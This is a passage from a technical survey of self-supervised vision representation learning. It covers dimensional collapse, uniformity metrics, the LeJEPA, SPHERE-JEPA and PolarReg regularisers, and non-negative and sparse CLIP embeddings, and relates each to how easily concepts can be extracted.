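Wang and Isola's uniformity measure is nearly blind to this kind of collapse. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere in r of the available dimensions. With t = 2, each random pair with cosine c contributes exp(−4 + 4c) to the average. For large r, the cosine is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/r, so the average of exp(4c) is about exp(8/r), and the score is

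uniformity ≈ −4 + 8/r

Reducing the number of dimensions used from 256 to 128 changes the uniformity score only from −3.97 to −3.94, because random directions are nearly perpendicular in both cases, so typical distances between embeddings hardly change. Spreading embeddings over the full sphere still gives the best score, but using the extra dimensions improves it very little. The score is also ambiguous, because −3.75 could come from an even spread over 32 dimensions or from mild clustering in 256.

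Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) formalize this weakness in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*. They propose that reordering the examples or duplicating all of them should not change a uniformity measure, and that appending copies of existing features or coordinates that are always zero should worsen the score. Wang and Isola's measure passes only the reordering test. Its failure on duplicated examples matters little for large sets, where coincident pairs are a tiny share of the total. Its failure on zero coordinates is more serious. Adding them doesn't change any distance between embeddings, so a measure computed only from those distances can't reflect how many dimensions were available.

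Their replacement is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. It treats the embeddings as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and compares them with an isotropic Gaussian that approximates the uniform sphere in all m dimensions:

W₂ = √(‖μ‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√m) tr Σ^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For an even spread over r of m dimensions this becomes √(2 − 2√(r/m)), which depends on the share of dimensions in use.

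| Dimensions used, out of 256 | Uniformity (t = 2) | W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | −3.97 | 0 |
| 128 | −3.94 | 0.77 |
| 64 | −3.88 | 1.00 |
| 32 | −3.75 | 1.14 |

In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the old measure barely changed even when 80% of the coordinates were zero, whereas W₂ kept changing as the share of zeros grew. *T-REGS* (2025) repeats the test in 1,024 dimensions and finds similar sensitivity in a loss based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points.

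W₂, in turn, can miss clusters because it depends only on the mean and covariance, and so measures isotropy rather than uniformity. The two measures are better used together. Newer regularisers call for the same caution, since SIGReg can also fail to detect low rank.

Adding W₂ to the training loss of MoCo v2, another contrastive method, left no collapsed dimensions and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.27% to 63.68%. Adding the old measure raised it to 61.21%. Barlow Twins, which already decorrelates its dimensions, gained only 0.28 points from W₂. Across methods, the number of dimensions in use predicts accuracy poorly. BYOL, which uses no negatives, scored 63.66% with a W₂ of 1.20, and MoCo v2 trained with W₂ scored almost the same with a W₂ of 0.28. Embeddings spread evenly over 8% and 92% of the dimensions, respectively, would give those W₂ values.

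In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) use an encoder that maps each input to a distribution instead of a point, and a penalty that pulls this distribution towards the uniform distribution on the sphere. They too report less collapse than with SimCLR, while the clusters remain.

### What collapse does to concept extraction

If the variance along a direction is exactly zero, two inputs that differ only in the corresponding property have identical vectors, so no probe can distinguish them and no SAE can recover the property. More often the variance is tiny but not zero. A probe trained on labels may still amplify the weak signal if there isn't too much noise. An SAE is much less likely to find it, because a direction at 1% of the typical strength carries 0.01% of the typical variance, and leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error.

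The one-layer model predicts that training discards what the augmentations disturb. Consistent with this, the SimCLR paper found that the head's output holds much less information than the layer before it about which transformation was applied to an image. It notes that the head can remove information such as colour or orientation. A researcher who looks for a colour direction after the head might therefore wrongly conclude that the model never represented colour.

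Collapse can make the remaining space easier to read if it removes some features and leaves the others as far apart as before, because there are then fewer directions to find and no extra interference. If the same number of features share fewer dimensions, interference rises. For example, 256 features in 256 dimensions can all be perpendicular, but in 128 dimensions the root-mean-square cosine between them is at least 0.063.

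Low-rank embeddings can also describe the data correctly. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) reports experiments on paired data with a known number of shared hidden factors. When the embeddings had more dimensions than factors, the shared signal occupied a subspace with about as many dimensions as there were factors. In *PEIRA*, Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026) show that, for a class of methods without negatives, a direction can survive training only if its correlation between the two views is at least 2√λ, where λ is the regularisation strength. At λ = 0.01, training drops every direction with a correlation below 0.2. Those directions may include both noise and concepts hidden in one view.

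Measurements of finished models need the same care. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, computed participation ratios for 26 vision encoders. The contrastive model MoCo v3 had a ratio equal to 11% of its dimensions, or about 84 out of 768. This low ratio is compatible with one dominant direction and no lost ones, so it doesn't establish severe collapse. The largest eigenvalue holds about 10% of the variance, which alone would limit the ratio to about 90 even if the other 767 directions shared the rest equally.

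Chung and Kim also tested whether the encoders represent which shape is in which position. The participation ratio had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on this task. The two best models, Barlow Twins and VICReg, had ratios of 11% and 6%.

The clearest evidence on SAEs comes from language models trained without a contrastive loss. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) calculated effective rank, an entropy-based measure similar to the participation ratio. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between words, and about 90% for the model's other main activations. SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead entries, which never became active over 10 million tokens. This is probably because SAE training starts from random directions, many of which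 point largely outside the subspace the activations use. When Wang and colleagues started the dictionary inside that subspace and used an optimiser suited to sparse updates, the share of dead entries in an SAE with a million entries fell from 87% to below 1%, and reconstruction improved.

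## Prescribing the distribution of embeddings: LeJEPA, SPHERE-JEPA and PolarReg

In contrastive training, the final distribution of embeddings depends on where attraction and repulsion balance. Since late 2025, several groups have instead specified a target distribution and added a loss term that measures how far a batch of embeddings is from it. They disagree about which distribution to use and whether training reaches it.

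The methods in this section are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which train a network to predict the embedding of one view of an input, such as a crop of a photograph, from the embedding of another view. A network can make this task trivial by giving every input the same embedding. Earlier JEPAs prevent this with devices found largely by trial and error, such as a "teacher" copy of the network whose weights lag behind. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these devices with a single explicit term in the training loss.

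### The argument for a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun assume that the people who train an encoder don't know what tasks it will be used for. They therefore look for the distribution of embeddings that minimizes the worst-case error of a simple predictor later fitted to the frozen encoder.

Isotropic embeddings, whose covariance matrix has equal eigenvalues, are best for a linear probe. The variance of the probe's fitted coefficients across training sets is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ. If the total variance of the embeddings is fixed, this sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.5 and 0.5 give 2.67, which raises the coefficients' variance by a third. If the probe penalises large coefficients, unequal eigenvalues also increase the bias on at least one task.

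Many distributions are isotropic, including the four points on a circle from the opening section. To choose among them, Balestriero and LeCun consider predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. Where the density of embeddings changes steeply, most of a point's neighbours lie on its denser side, which biases the average. Among distributions with a given variance, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises this bias.

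Both results concern the worst possible task, but Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. If most tasks depend on the same few properties of an image, giving those properties more variance makes them easier to learn. This makes other tasks harder, but those tasks may never arise in practice.

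### How SIGReg tests a batch

Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), compares them along one direction at a time. It draws random unit vectors, called slices, and takes the dot product of every embedding in the batch with each slice. If the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, these dot products follow a standard normal distribution along every slice. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are the same if their projections agree in every direction, so the converse holds when every direction is checked.

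For each slice, SIGReg averages exp(itx) over the projected values x in the batch, at several values of t. This average is the characteristic function of the projected values. For a standard normal distribution, the characteristic function is exp(−t²/2). The Epps–Pulley statistic is the squared difference between the two functions, weighted and summed over t, then multiplied by the batch size. Balestriero and LeCun recommend using 17 values of t between −5 and 5, and 1,024 slices redrawn at every training step.

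One of their test cases shows that this can detect structure that a covariance check misses. Points in a plane lie on the lines y = x and y = −x, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate is normal and the covariance matrix is the identity, yet most of the plane is empty. Half the points land exactly on zero when projected onto the diagonal, so the projection's characteristic function at t = 2 is 0.51, compared with 0.14 for a normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun placed this distribution in two of 1,024 dimensions, and gradient descent on SIGReg spread the points out properly, even with only ten random slices per step.

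LeJEPA's full loss is

(1 − λ) × attraction + λ × SIGReg

where attraction is the mean squared distance between each view's embedding and the average embedding of the image's large crops, and λ is usually 0.05. The loss doesn't fix the length of the embeddings, but the Gaussian target nearly does. In d dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has a length close to √d, so at d = 256 the lengths cluster around 16 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The target is therefore a thin shell around a sphere.

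The method trained about 50 architectures without a teacher, and none collapsed. A linear probe on a large vision transformer (ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

### The argument for a uniform sphere

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) ask the same worst-case question but reach a different answer, because they also allow distributions confined to a curved surface, which LeJEPA's analysis excludes. For predictors that average the k nearest neighbours, the uniform distribution minimises the worst-case bias on any given closed surface, while for a Gaussian the leading term of that bias grows without limit.

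The two analyses differ partly because they define neighbours differently. Balestriero and LeCun average over all embeddings within a fixed radius. Nicollier and colleagues use a fixed number of neighbours, so the radius grows where embeddings are sparse. For a Gaussian, this means the radius keeps growing with distance from the centre.

Nicollier and colleagues single out the sphere among closed surfaces using kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear predictor based on similarities between examples. When the similarity is exp(κx·y), with κ > 0, the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises the worst-case bias. This distribution is isotropic, so it also meets the linear criterion. The guarantee covers only these predictors on frozen embeddings.

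SUSReg scales the embeddings to length 1, projects them onto random directions and applies the same test as SIGReg, but with a different target distribution. The target is the distribution of one coordinate of a random unit vector, which has density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Normalising embeddings that follow a perfect isotropic Gaussian also distributes them uniformly on the sphere. However, training with SIGReg and normalising afterwards is not equivalent to using SUSReg, because with finite batches SIGReg partly works to correct the embeddings' lengths, which normalisation then discards.

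| Linear-probe accuracy | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/14, one run | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| The same with a teacher network, one run | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny, mean of four runs | 70.71% | 71.91% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18, mean of four runs | 72.46% | 71.22% |
| Galaxy10 (galaxy images), ResNet-50, mean of four runs | 75.03% | 72.13% |

The 1.8-point gain on full ImageNet is weak evidence for the sphere. It comes from a single run per method, and adding a teacher network improved both methods by more than eight points. Das and Chaudhari trained a similar-sized LeJEPA model for the same 100 epochs with a different recipe and got 72.1%, so the recipe matters far more than the choice between a Gaussian and a sphere.

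The gain also doesn't appear where the theory predicts it. Both targets are isotropic, so neither has an advantage under the linear criterion, while the argument about neighbours predicts an advantage for the sphere. Yet nearest-neighbour accuracy without a teacher was 50.4% for both methods. The results of a retrieval task with computer-generated textures fit the theory better, as the nearest neighbour had the right texture for 89.0% of queries with SPHERE-JEPA and 78.2% with LeJEPA.

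Exact uniformity would also limit how tightly a class can cluster. If a class contains 1% of the embeddings on an evenly filled sphere in 256 dimensions, the mean cosine between its members is at most about 0.03, even when the class fills a round cap. Contrastive encoders trained at low temperature had similar mean cosines within classes, and a linear probe could still distinguish the classes.

### From slices back to pairs

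In a follow-up, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA*, average SUSReg over all possible slices analytically, which removes the noise from drawing them at random. The result depends only on the cosine c between each pair of embeddings in the batch, through the function

k(c) = mean of exp(−(1 − c)t²)

where t is one coordinate of a random unit vector. Minimising the average of k over pairs pushes embeddings apart, so a method without explicit negatives repels pairs of examples just as InfoNCE does.

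The repulsion is nearly equally strong for all pairs of embeddings. At d = 256, t² averages 1/256, so k is almost a straight line, and its slope is only about 2% steeper for coincident embeddings than for opposite ones. InfoNCE behaves this way at a very high temperature, where it does little to break up clusters.

With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, the exact version raised SPHERE-JEPA's accuracy from 71.22% to 72.17%, close to LeJEPA's result. On Galaxy10 it raised accuracy from 72.13% to 76.78%, above LeJEPA's. Noise from the random slices therefore explains much of SPHERE-JEPA's low accuracy on these two datasets, although LeJEPA might benefit from the same correction.

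Nicollier and colleagues also tried a kernel that keeps only the two smoothest kinds of variation over the sphere. It depends only on the mean and second moments of the embeddings, so it encourages isotropy rather than uniformity. It scored 72.26% on ImageNet-100, no worse than kernels that are also sensitive to finer unevenness, so isotropy may be enough for these classification results.

Another variant, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes a logarithm for each embedding separately, as InfoNCE does, and pushes each embedding away from its own near neighbours. It scored only 67.72% on ImageNet-100 but was the best at texture retrieval, ranking the right texture first for 95.3% of queries, compared with 88.7% for SUSReg. This is another case of the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, except that each texture is its own category, so separating individual items helps. This variant also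 had ten times the regularisation weight and a narrower kernel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence.

### Collapsed batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari tested whether a low SIGReg score means that embeddings are close to an isotropic Gaussian. They confined each batch of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions to a random subspace and used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg within it. They accepted a batch if its score fell below the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 batches drawn from a true Gaussian.

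SIGReg accepted 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. It accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions, and these scored lower than any of the true Gaussian batches. The optimised batches are the relevant test because training also lowers SIGReg by gradient descent, though batches confined to a random subspace would be easier to detect.

The failure comes from sampling noise. If embeddings with the right total variance occupy only r of d dimensions, their variance along a random slice still averages 1. Across slices, it varies with a standard deviation of

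√(2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)))

which is 0.17 for r = 32 and 0.10 for r = 48 when d is 64. But even in a true Gaussian batch of 256, the measured variance along a slice has a standard deviation of √(2/256), or 0.09, because the sample is finite. The signal of collapse is therefore hardly larger than the noise.

Drawing more slices changes neither number. A larger batch reduces the noise, and with 1,024 embeddings SIGReg rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions. The problem is worse in higher dimensions, and at d = 256 the test accepts a batch in which three-quarters of the dimensions have collapsed.

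In real training, the embeddings also differ from the target. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg and 64-dimensional embeddings on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The embeddings' participation ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200, compared with 64 for the Gaussian target. The embeddings still have to be measured, because a low loss and a proof about the ideal distribution don't establish that training reached the target.

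Another weakness of SIGReg is that its gradient vanishes as all the embeddings shrink towards a single point, when a strong correction is most needed (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026, *VISReg*). When every projection x is near zero, cos(tx) is flat, so small movements barely change the characteristic function. VISReg handles scale and shape separately. One term pushes the standard deviation of each coordinate towards 1, with a gradient that stays strong during collapse. Another divides out the scale, sorts the projections along each slice and compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian.

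Wu and colleagues report the largest benefits on datasets with low-rank or very unbalanced content. The change matters less on ordinary data. In Das and Chaudhari's compiled results, VISReg and LeJEPA both reach 75.6% on ImageNet with a large vision transformer after 100 epochs.

*UR-JEPA* (2026) raises the opposite objection, that SIGReg pushes embeddings to fill every dimension even if the data vary in only a few ways. It replaces the Gaussian with a target that specifies fewer dimensions. A participation ratio below 64 means that the embeddings don't match SIGReg's target, but this is not necessarily a defect because low rank can accurately describe the data, as the previous section noted.

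### Why length should depend on direction

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian is the wrong target because it conflicts with LeJEPA's attraction term. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but attraction makes the two dependent.

Suppose all views of image i have embeddings of the same length ρᵢ. Let Dᵢ be the disagreement between the views, the sum of squared distances between their unit directions and the average of those directions. The attraction term is then proportional to

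sum of ρᵢ²Dᵢ over all images

Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.5, and one embedding must have length 17 and the other length 15. If the first image gets the longer embedding, the sum of squared length times disagreement is 289 × 0.1 + 225 × 0.5 = 141.4. Swapping the lengths raises it to 167.0. A regulariser that depends only on the set of lengths has the same value in both cases, so attraction favours giving the shorter embedding to the second, more ambiguous image.

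Views disagree most for images that are hard to classify, such as those with a small or partly hidden object. The embeddings of these images tend to lie between classes, while those of clear examples lie near the centre of their class, so length comes to depend on direction. Das and Chaudhari found that the further an embedding pointed from the average of its class, the shorter it was. This held on three datasets, in encoders trained with SIGReg and in encoders trained with their own method.

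The conflict may explain why LeJEPA is sensitive to the weight λ. Das and Chaudhari report that its accuracy on ImageNet-100 varies by up to 7.7 points with λ, although Balestriero and LeCun describe its performance as stable.

### PolarReg's two constraints

A vector follows an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its length has the right distribution, its direction is uniform on the sphere, and the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari's regulariser, PolarReg, enforces the first two conditions but not independence.

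It sorts the lengths of all embeddings in the batch and compares them with evenly spaced quantiles of the chi distribution, which is the distribution of lengths for a standard Gaussian. For direction, it averages the views of each image, computes the cosine between every pair of images, sorts these cosines and compares them with the quantiles expected for uniformly random directions. Directions are uniform exactly when the cosines between independent pairs have this distribution.

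Comparing pairs of embeddings makes low rank easy to detect. When 256 unit vectors are confined to 48 of 64 dimensions, their mean squared cosine is at least 0.0170. For random directions in all 64 dimensions, it is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. The same lower bound limits how far apart feature directions can be, but here it is applied to examples. PolarReg's direction penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

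The embeddings can't collapse even without the independence condition. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions each have the right distribution, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix is within 2/√d of 1. At d = 256, their exact bound puts the eigenvalues between 0.88 and 1.12.

The comparison of the variants used ImageNet-100 and a mid-sized vision transformer trained for 100 epochs. The dependence score in the table would be near zero if length and direction were independent.

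| Regulariser | Accuracy | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence penalties | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction penalties | 81.00% | 114.7 |
| Full PolarReg | 82.42% | – |

Enforcing the Gaussian more effectively improves on SIGReg by about one point, and no longer enforcing independence adds another. The second gain supports the argument about ambiguous images, though any extra penalty might reduce accuracy somewhat.

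The full version improves the optimisation by replacing penalties, whose weights need retuning for each dataset, with a target position for each embedding. The target is a set step from the embedding towards the required length and direction, and the method pulls the embedding towards it. Das and Chaudhari used the same step sizes for all their main results.

On the full ImageNet, a large vision transformer trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg. Methods that rely on teacher networks still do better with the mid-sized model, which after 400 epochs reached 76.7% with PolarReg, 78.2% with DINO and 79.8% with iBOT.

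### Length as a signal of ambiguity

If ambiguous images have shorter embeddings, embedding length can measure confidence without labels. Das and Chaudhari sorted the ImageNet validation images by embedding length and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on those with the longest embeddings. Accuracy rose steadily from 76.7% on all the images to 91.8% on the 10% with the longest embeddings. A classifier's predicted probabilities also tend to separate easy images from hard ones, so a practical test would be whether length adds information beyond those probabilities.

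An embedding's length also helps detect images unlike the training data. Because PolarReg prescribes the distribution of lengths, the threshold that should reject a given share of ordinary images is known before training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Das and Chaudhari report that this test scored 0.80 for galaxies, 0.82 for chest X-rays and 0.95 for retina scans. It scored 0.50 for mild blur and halved contrast, probably because the training augmentations include such changes and teach the encoder to ignore them.

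Scaling embeddings to length 1 discards this signal, a drawback of the spherical methods that accuracy figures don't reflect. The signal may still be present before normalisation. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) measured the unnormalised embeddings of SimCLR and SimSiam, whose losses use only cosines. Models trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter embeddings for new CIFAR-10 images than for training images, and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images. Using length this way therefore requires storing the unnormalised vectors, though without PolarReg's constraint no threshold is known in advance.

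With PolarReg, the projection head also has to be kept, because the prescribed distribution applies to the lengths of its 256-dimensional output. The linear probe instead uses the encoder's output from before the head.

### Accuracy is not concept extraction

The papers that propose LeJEPA, SPHERE-JEPA, VISReg and PolarReg don't test whether their regularisers make concepts easier to extract. They report results for linear probes, nearest-neighbour classification, retrieval and segmentation, and show pictures that colour each image patch by where its features fall along the main directions of variation. In LeJEPA's pictures, objects and backgrounds have different colours, so the leading directions carry some meaning.

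Linear probes do not show whether an SAE would find a direction for stripes or fur without labels, or whether steering along it would work. All these regularisers also act on the output of a projection head, not on the earlier layer researchers would usually study.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) comes closer to the question by training an SAE with 16,384 entries on V-JEPA 2, a video JEPA. V-JEPA 2 uses none of these regularisers, so the work can't show what they contribute. A direct test would be to train encoders that differ only in their regulariser (SIGReg, SUSReg or PolarReg), then compare the SAEs fitted to each.

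The nearest result is a theoretical one in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), which assumes that independent Gaussian variables generate the data and that the embeddings are exactly Gaussian. Under these assumptions, minimising LeJEPA's attraction term recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection. A linear probe trained with labels could then read each variable, but each coordinate of the embedding may mix many of them. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover the variables individually, which the Gaussian target can't do because rotation doesn't change it.

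## Why evenly spread embeddings have no readable axes, and what non-negativity changes

Concepts usually can't be found in a contrastively trained model by reading the coordinates of its output embedding one at a time, which would be the simplest method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, 2024) looked at the images with the highest values on each coordinate of a SimCLR model's output and found that a single coordinate often mixed unrelated classes, such as planes and dogs. They trace this to a symmetry of the loss, which a small change to the network mostly removes.

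### Rotations that the loss ignores

InfoNCE and its relatives depend on the embeddings only through the dot products of pairs. If R is a rotation, then

Rf(x) · Rf(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

for every pair of inputs, so rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged. It follows that every rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. A network that ends in a linear layer can produce any of these solutions by multiplying that layer's weights by R.

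Suppose every cat has the embedding (1, 0) and every dog has the embedding (0, 1). The first coordinate means "cat" and the second means "dog". Rotating both vectors anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for cats and (−0.71, 0.71) for dogs. The cosine between the two vectors is still 0, but the first coordinate now has opposite signs for cats and dogs, and the second is the same for both. In hundreds of dimensions, a typical rotation spreads every feature over all the coordinates.

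This argument applies only to the layer that feeds the loss. Earlier layers apply functions such as ReLU to each neuron separately, so rotating their activations would change what the network computes. Some common optimisers adjust each weight separately, which could favour particular axes even when the loss doesn't.

### What non-negativity rules out

Wang and colleagues add a ReLU to the end of the network, so no coordinate can be negative, and otherwise train as before. This rules out the dog vector (−0.71, 0.71) in the example. Every rotation of (1, 0) and (0, 1) other than a full turn makes some coordinate negative, and the only other allowed arrangement with the same dot products swaps the two coordinates.

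Non-negativity also changes how repulsion works. Two non-negative embeddings have a dot product of 0 only if they share no active coordinates, whereas embeddings with negative values can share many, because positive and negative products cancel. Pushing two inputs apart therefore means giving them different active coordinates, which makes the embeddings sparse.

Non-negative embeddings cannot be spread uniformly over the whole sphere. In d dimensions, non-negative unit vectors cover 1/2^d of the sphere (a quarter of the circle when d = 2), and the cosine between any two of them is at least 0. At most d groups of inputs can be exactly perpendicular to one another, because each group needs its own coordinates, so a model that separates many concepts this way needs an embedding with many dimensions.

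The range of rotations that non-negativity allows depends on the data. If the two embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), they can rotate together by almost 37 degrees in either direction without producing a negative coordinate. Non-negativity fixes the axes only if some embeddings lie on them.

### When the solution is unique

Wang and colleagues turn this into an identifiability theorem, which states when every optimal solution must represent the same hidden properties. It concerns a simpler relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

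−2 × mean of f(x)·f(y) over positive pairs + mean of (f(x)·f(x′))² over random pairs

Minimising this loss is equivalent to factorising a matrix whose entries record how often two inputs form a positive pair. The version with a ReLU is a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method known for splitting images of faces into recognisable parts.

The theorem assumes that each input belongs to one or more hidden classes, and that a positive pair consists of two independent draws from the same class. The embedding must have as many coordinates as there are classes, and each class must contain at least one input that belongs to no other. Then the optimal solution is unique apart from the order of its coordinates. The coordinate for class c equals

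P(c | x) / √P(c)

where P(c | x) is the probability that input x belongs to c, and P(c) is the share of the data in c. An input that certainly belongs to a class with 1% of the data has the value 10 on that coordinate. For a class with 25% of the data, the value is 2.

The proof extends the two-dimensional example. Any two optimal solutions have the same dot products, so multiplying one by an orthogonal matrix T (a rotation or reflection) gives the other. An input that belongs only to class c has a single active coordinate, so multiplying it by T picks out one row of T. That row can't contain negative entries, because the other solution is also non-negative. If every class has such an input, all of T is non-negative. The rows of T must also be perpendicular, and non-negative rows are perpendicular only if they are never nonzero in the same position. T can therefore only reorder the coordinates.

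The choice of positive pairs determines the classes in this theorem, and these classes need not match human concepts. If each positive pair is two crops of one photograph, perhaps only crops of that photograph count as independent draws from the same class. Each photograph would then be its own class, and the theorem would require one coordinate per photograph. The theorem is informative about concepts only if augmentation links different photographs of the same kind of object.

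Wang and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 images with others of the same labelled class, so that the hidden classes were known. The non-negative model's activity was then concentrated in about ten coordinates, matching the ten classes, while the ordinary model used its coordinates about equally. With normal augmentations, the requirement that each class have an input belonging to it alone held only roughly, since even the sparsest images activated two coordinates.

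### Sparsity, consistency and which coordinates matter

For a typical image, about 90% of the coordinates were zero in the non-negative version of SimCLR, and practically none were in the original. Class consistency, the share of the images activating a coordinate that belong to the most common class among them, also rose.

An ordinary sparsity penalty did not have the same effect as a ReLU. With the spectral loss on CIFAR-10, penalizing the sum of absolute values left only 0.03% of coordinates at zero and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%. The ReLU version had 70% zeros and 88.6% accuracy. A penalty shrinks values towards zero, but small training steps rarely land exactly on it, whereas a ReLU sets negative values to exactly zero.

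Deleting coordinates gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues kept 512 of the 2,048 output coordinates of models trained on ImageNet-100, choosing them at random or by average activation. The retrieval score in the table measures how many of the ten nearest images have the right class, with more weight on the nearest.

| Coordinates kept | SimCLR, linear probe | Non-negative, linear probe | SimCLR, retrieval | Non-negative, retrieval |
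|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% | 10.2 | 14.2 |

In SimCLR, any quarter of the coordinates works about as well as any other, as expected if each feature is spread over all of them. In the non-negative model, the choice matters a great deal, and the most active quarter contains nearly all the information needed for the tasks.

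The gains are concentrated in the top coordinates. A disentanglement score, which measures how much information about the input a coordinate carries that the others don't, rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100 coordinates but only from 0.47 to 0.48 averaged over all of them. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known factors such as position and size, another score rose from 0.037 to 0.065 out of a maximum of 1, so the coordinates are still far from representing one factor each.

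### Sparse CLIP

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs don't. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU after the last layer of each encoder and lengthened the embedding from 768 coordinates to 55,296. They then trained a large vision transformer on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs.

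In small-scale tests, the two changes depended on each other. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and a longer embedding without the ReLU didn't improve it. This fits the geometry, since non-negative embeddings need many coordinates to keep concepts apart. The ReLU also worked better than an explicit sparsity penalty and a rule that kept only the 512 largest values. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU letting sparsity develop gradually, whereas the alternatives impose it from the start.

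Raising the minimum for CLIP's learned temperature also made the embeddings sparser. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation. One possibility is that a small difference in cosine is enough to tell the right caption from a wrong one at a low temperature, but at a higher temperature the wrong captions must get closer to a cosine of 0, which requires different active coordinates.

The table compares two sparse models with an ordinary one. Zero-shot classification assigns an image to the class whose name has the most similar embedding, without further training. The retrieval rows give the share of queries for which the correct item ranked first.

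| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, minimum τ = 0.02 | Sparse, minimum τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot, mean of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Zero-shot, ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity does little harm to classification accuracy. The small average gain comes mostly from one dataset of unusually hard photographs, and the sparse models did worse on three of the six datasets. The extra coordinates also increase the image encoder's parameter count by 14%, which may explain some of the accuracy. Retrieval accuracy drops more, perhaps because the sparse models mostly encode an image's main subject while the captions mention several things. Each input still activates about 365 of the 55,296 coordinates (0.66%),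 almost half the length of the ordinary embedding.

Qin and colleagues measured each feature's interpretability by using the original CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the images that activate it. On ImageNet, the average was 0.55 to 0.56 for the sparse models and 0.52 for two existing SAEs trained on CLIP, against a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. About 87% of the sparse models' features were active on some images, compared with 41% to 45% for the SAEs. The SAEs were trained on other CLIP models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with sparsity. An SAE trained on the ordinary CLIP in the table would be a fairer comparison.

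The clearer advantage is that most features respond to both images and text, whereas earlier SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings mostly found features for one or the other. This makes it easy to name a feature by running a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding those that activate it most. Features for dogs, Britishness and David Beckham all had matching words and images. But the meanings weren't fixed early, and the Beckham feature had responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling before it responded to Beckham.

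Qin and colleagues also steered a language model that receives images through the sparse encoder. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they set the features for the true label to zero and raised those for a random other label. The model's descriptions shifted from the true label towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked best, because stronger edits to more features often produced abnormally long, broken answers. The experiment varied only the number of features and the strength of the edit, so it doesn't show whether sparse coordinates are better for steering than directions found in an ordinary CLIP.

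### Adding repulsion to a sparse autoencoder

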